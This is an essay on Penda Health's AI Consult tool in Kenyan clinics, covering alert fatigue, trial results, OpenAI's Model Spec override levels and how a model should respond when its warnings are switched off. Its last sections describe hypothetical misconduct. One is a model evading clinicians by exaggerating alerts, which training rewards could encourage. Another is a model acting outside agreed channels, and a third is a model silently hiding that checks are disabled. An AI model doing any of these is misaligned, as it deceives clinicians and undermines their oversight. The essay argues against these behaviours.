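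Penda limited alert fatigue mainly by rewriting the model's instructions to include examples of what should and shouldn't set off a red alert. Missing vital signs still set off red alerts because a clinician can hardly make a diagnosis without them. Gaps in the patient's history had set off so many red alerts that Penda relaxed the standard, even though the alerts were reasonable. Penda also stopped the model from recommending tests that the clinics didn't offer.

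Other problems came from the software around the model. Acknowledging one red alert could trigger a new check of half-written notes, which produced another red alert. The first design also had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming.

### Did clinicians heed the warnings?

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between late January and mid-April 2025. The model also ran for clinicians without access, but its alerts were hidden, as in a silent trial. This let the researchers compare how many dangers remained when clinicians saw the alerts and when they didn't.

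The main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the model's last check of at least one part of the visit was red. At first this was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were making little difference. Penda's staff reviewed the ignored red alerts and found that most were good, whereas a learned filter might have classified the alerts as useless.

Penda then sped up the software, appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others, and told each clinician how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Clinicians with the tool also began setting off fewer red alerts, which suggests that they were learning from the alerts.

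Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Visits with the tool took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

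These results are encouraging, but the raters agreed only moderately, and they judged the notes without seeing the patients. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than it improves care. The left-in-red rate has a similar weakness, because a clinician can turn a red alert green by tailoring the note to the model. The colours were also only a rough guide to diagnostic errors, which physicians found in 46% of visits left in red for diagnosis and 21% of those left in green.

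Two patients died in cases that reviewers thought correct use of the tool might have prevented. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group without access and could not see the red alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose clinician was in the group with access. The model produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but early in the rollout red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. If software had counted those alerts as ignored and learned from them, it could have treated a display fault as a clinician's decision.

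### The randomized trial that followed

A larger test of patient outcomes began in April 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and analysed results for 9,347 patients. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms, an unplanned hospital transfer, or death.

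Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). Michigan Public reports the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

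The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, which was ambitious for a tool that only comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial's results therefore make a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible. A panel of Kenyan family physicians, however, rated diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when clinicians had the tool.

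The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, and its verdicts bear directly on whether software should learn from overrides:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Yes or mostly, 92%; neutral, 4%; unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, 4% |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully, 20%; partly, 57%; not at all, 23% |
| Was the clinician's decision about following it justified? | Yes, 28%; no, 72% |

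If AI Consult had learned from these responses, most of them would have been decisions that the panel considered wrong. Counting clicks wouldn't have revealed this, because clinicians rejected the advice entirely in only 232 cases. At least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions therefore came after clinicians had followed the advice at least partly. Still, 4% of alerts gave poor advice, which is a good reason to let clinicians overrule the model.

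OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, but had no role in designing or analysing this trial. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes a caution that the findings may not apply in richer countries, where care is already better. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might give better advice without making clinicians more likely to follow it.

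### Which warnings can a company or user switch off?

A hospital that builds a tool on someone else's language model also depends on that developer's rules. OpenAI publishes its rules for its models' behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. The edition of October 2025, by OpenAI (2025), gives each rule a level of authority:

| Level | Who can override the rule |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, short of a new edition |
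| System | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | The company that builds a product on the model |
| User | That company or the user, by saying so |
| Guideline | Either of them, even by implication |

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants a fairly small set of rules that nobody can override and a larger set of defaults, so that users and companies have as much freedom as safety allows.

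Health warnings fit this scheme awkwardly because the root rules mostly prohibit dangerous actions, whereas a warning is something the model has to do. OpenAI also writes that when two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. That is sensible when someone asks for help with a weapon, but when a warning is needed, it means the model stays silent.

In the Spec, OpenAI promises people easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information", but only in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages, but does not require, other companies that build on its models to do the same, though they must still follow its usage policies. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, lists the rules of an earlier edition. One rule, which thezvi lists separately from the rules for users, is that the model should try to prevent imminent real-world harm. Another, which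 companies could change, is that it should give information but not regulated advice, such as medical advice.

This freedom is reasonable for a tool like AI Consult. A clinician treating a child with low oxygen doesn't need a reminder to call a doctor, and Penda could limit alert fatigue only because it could decide which warnings appeared.

Switching off warnings is much harder to defend for a chatbot that patients use alone. Suppose a clinic tells its chatbot to book appointments and discuss nothing else. A patient asks for an appointment next week because of crushing chest pain that began an hour ago. On a ward, a nurse might notice the danger even with the alert off, but this patient may have no other safeguard. One sentence telling the patient to call an ambulance is almost no burden to the clinic. No company should be able to switch that sentence off, provided it appears only when a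 life may be at risk. Patients would learn to skip it if it appeared after every mention of a headache.

OpenAI defends its trust in companies partly by arguing that companies with overly restrictive rules will lose customers to competitors. This argument works poorly in health care because patients rarely choose a clinic for its software. Users also may not see a company's instructions to the model, so they can't tell that a warning is missing.

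OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec, so a published rule doesn't guarantee that the warning will appear. A clinic should therefore test its chatbot with invented emergencies, under the same instructions it will use with patients. An instruction to discuss only appointments, for example, could also suppress the emergency advice.

### What should a model do when someone tells it to stop warning?

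Suppose a clinic uses a tool like AI Consult and its clinical director switches off warnings about drug interactions, because most of them are irrelevant. Developers could design the model to respond in four ways:

| Response | What the clinician sees | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | A green tick, as before | The clinician thinks the model has checked for interactions |
| Comply and state the gap | "No concerns. Drug interactions not checked" | Staff stop noticing the second sentence |
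| Warn once more | One last warning about a dangerous combination | More of the interruptions that the clinic wanted to stop |
| Escalate | A message goes to a senior colleague | Staff feel watched and write less in the notes |

Complying silently can deceive everyone except the director, even though it seems to show the most respect for the director's authority. The director decided that clinicians should get fewer warnings, not that they should believe the model had found no interactions. The system should normally state next to the green tick that some warnings are switched off. This carries out the director's decision and keeps the tick truthful without interrupting anyone.

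Should the model ever repeat a warning that a clinician has just dismissed? The dismissal is itself evidence about the patient. Take a sepsis alert that is right 12% of the time, and suppose that nurses who examine the patient dismiss 90% of the false alerts and 20% of the true ones. After a dismissal, the chance of sepsis is:

(0.12 × 0.2) / (0.12 × 0.2 + 0.88 × 0.9) ≈ 3%

A model that simply repeated the alert would fail to use what the nurse had found. But if a tired nurse dismisses 95% of all alerts without looking, a dismissal leaves the chance at 12%. The software often can't distinguish these two kinds of dismissal, although a specific reason or a newly entered pulse suggests that the nurse examined the patient.

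A second warning therefore makes most sense when something has changed since the first. If a patient's score rises from 12 to 17 after a nurse dismisses an alert, a new warning doesn't imply that the nurse was wrong to dismiss the first one, when the patient's condition was less worrying. Without new information, one repeat might be justified for a danger that could kill within minutes. Further repeats would be nagging, and clinicians in New York accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats.

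Escalation is more intrusive because it takes the warning to someone above the clinician. It can still be compatible with the hospital's authority if the hospital has agreed in advance which dangers qualify, how long to wait, and who gets the message. For example, if nobody responds to a very low oxygen reading within five minutes, the system could alert the senior nurse on duty. The first clinician should see that the message was sent, so that escalation doesn't become secret surveillance.

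The model shouldn't go outside the agreed channel, for example by writing to the patient's family or holding back a prescription. It has only the information in the notes, and a small share of AI Consult's red alerts contained unsafe or inappropriate advice. A model that acted alone whenever it was confident would sometimes cause harm that a clinician had tried to prevent. If the model stays within the channel, some patients will come to harm when it was right and the people in the channel also ignored it. At present that seems the better risk, because people can review and improve the channel.

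When clinicians ignore or disable a model's warnings, evading their decision would be worse than escalating openly. For example, the model could start labelling ignored yellow alerts red, or include a disabled warning in its general advice. Developers could accidentally train a model to do this by rewarding it for how often clinicians act on its warnings, since exaggerating a danger can get more of them to act. One of Penda's clinicians had already asked for a tool that exaggerated less. Clinicians who noticed the exaggeration would have good reason to trust red alerts less, including the accurate ones.

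Honesty and authority conflict most sharply when a manager tells the model to hide that a warning is off. The manager may fear that staff will object, or that a patient's lawyer will find a notice about it. A hospital has the authority to decide what the model checks, but not to make it mislead the people who rely on it. If the drug interaction warning is off and a nurse asks whether the model has checked for interactions, it should answer that it hasn't, whatever the manager's instructions. The nurse can then look up the drugs or ask a pharmacist.
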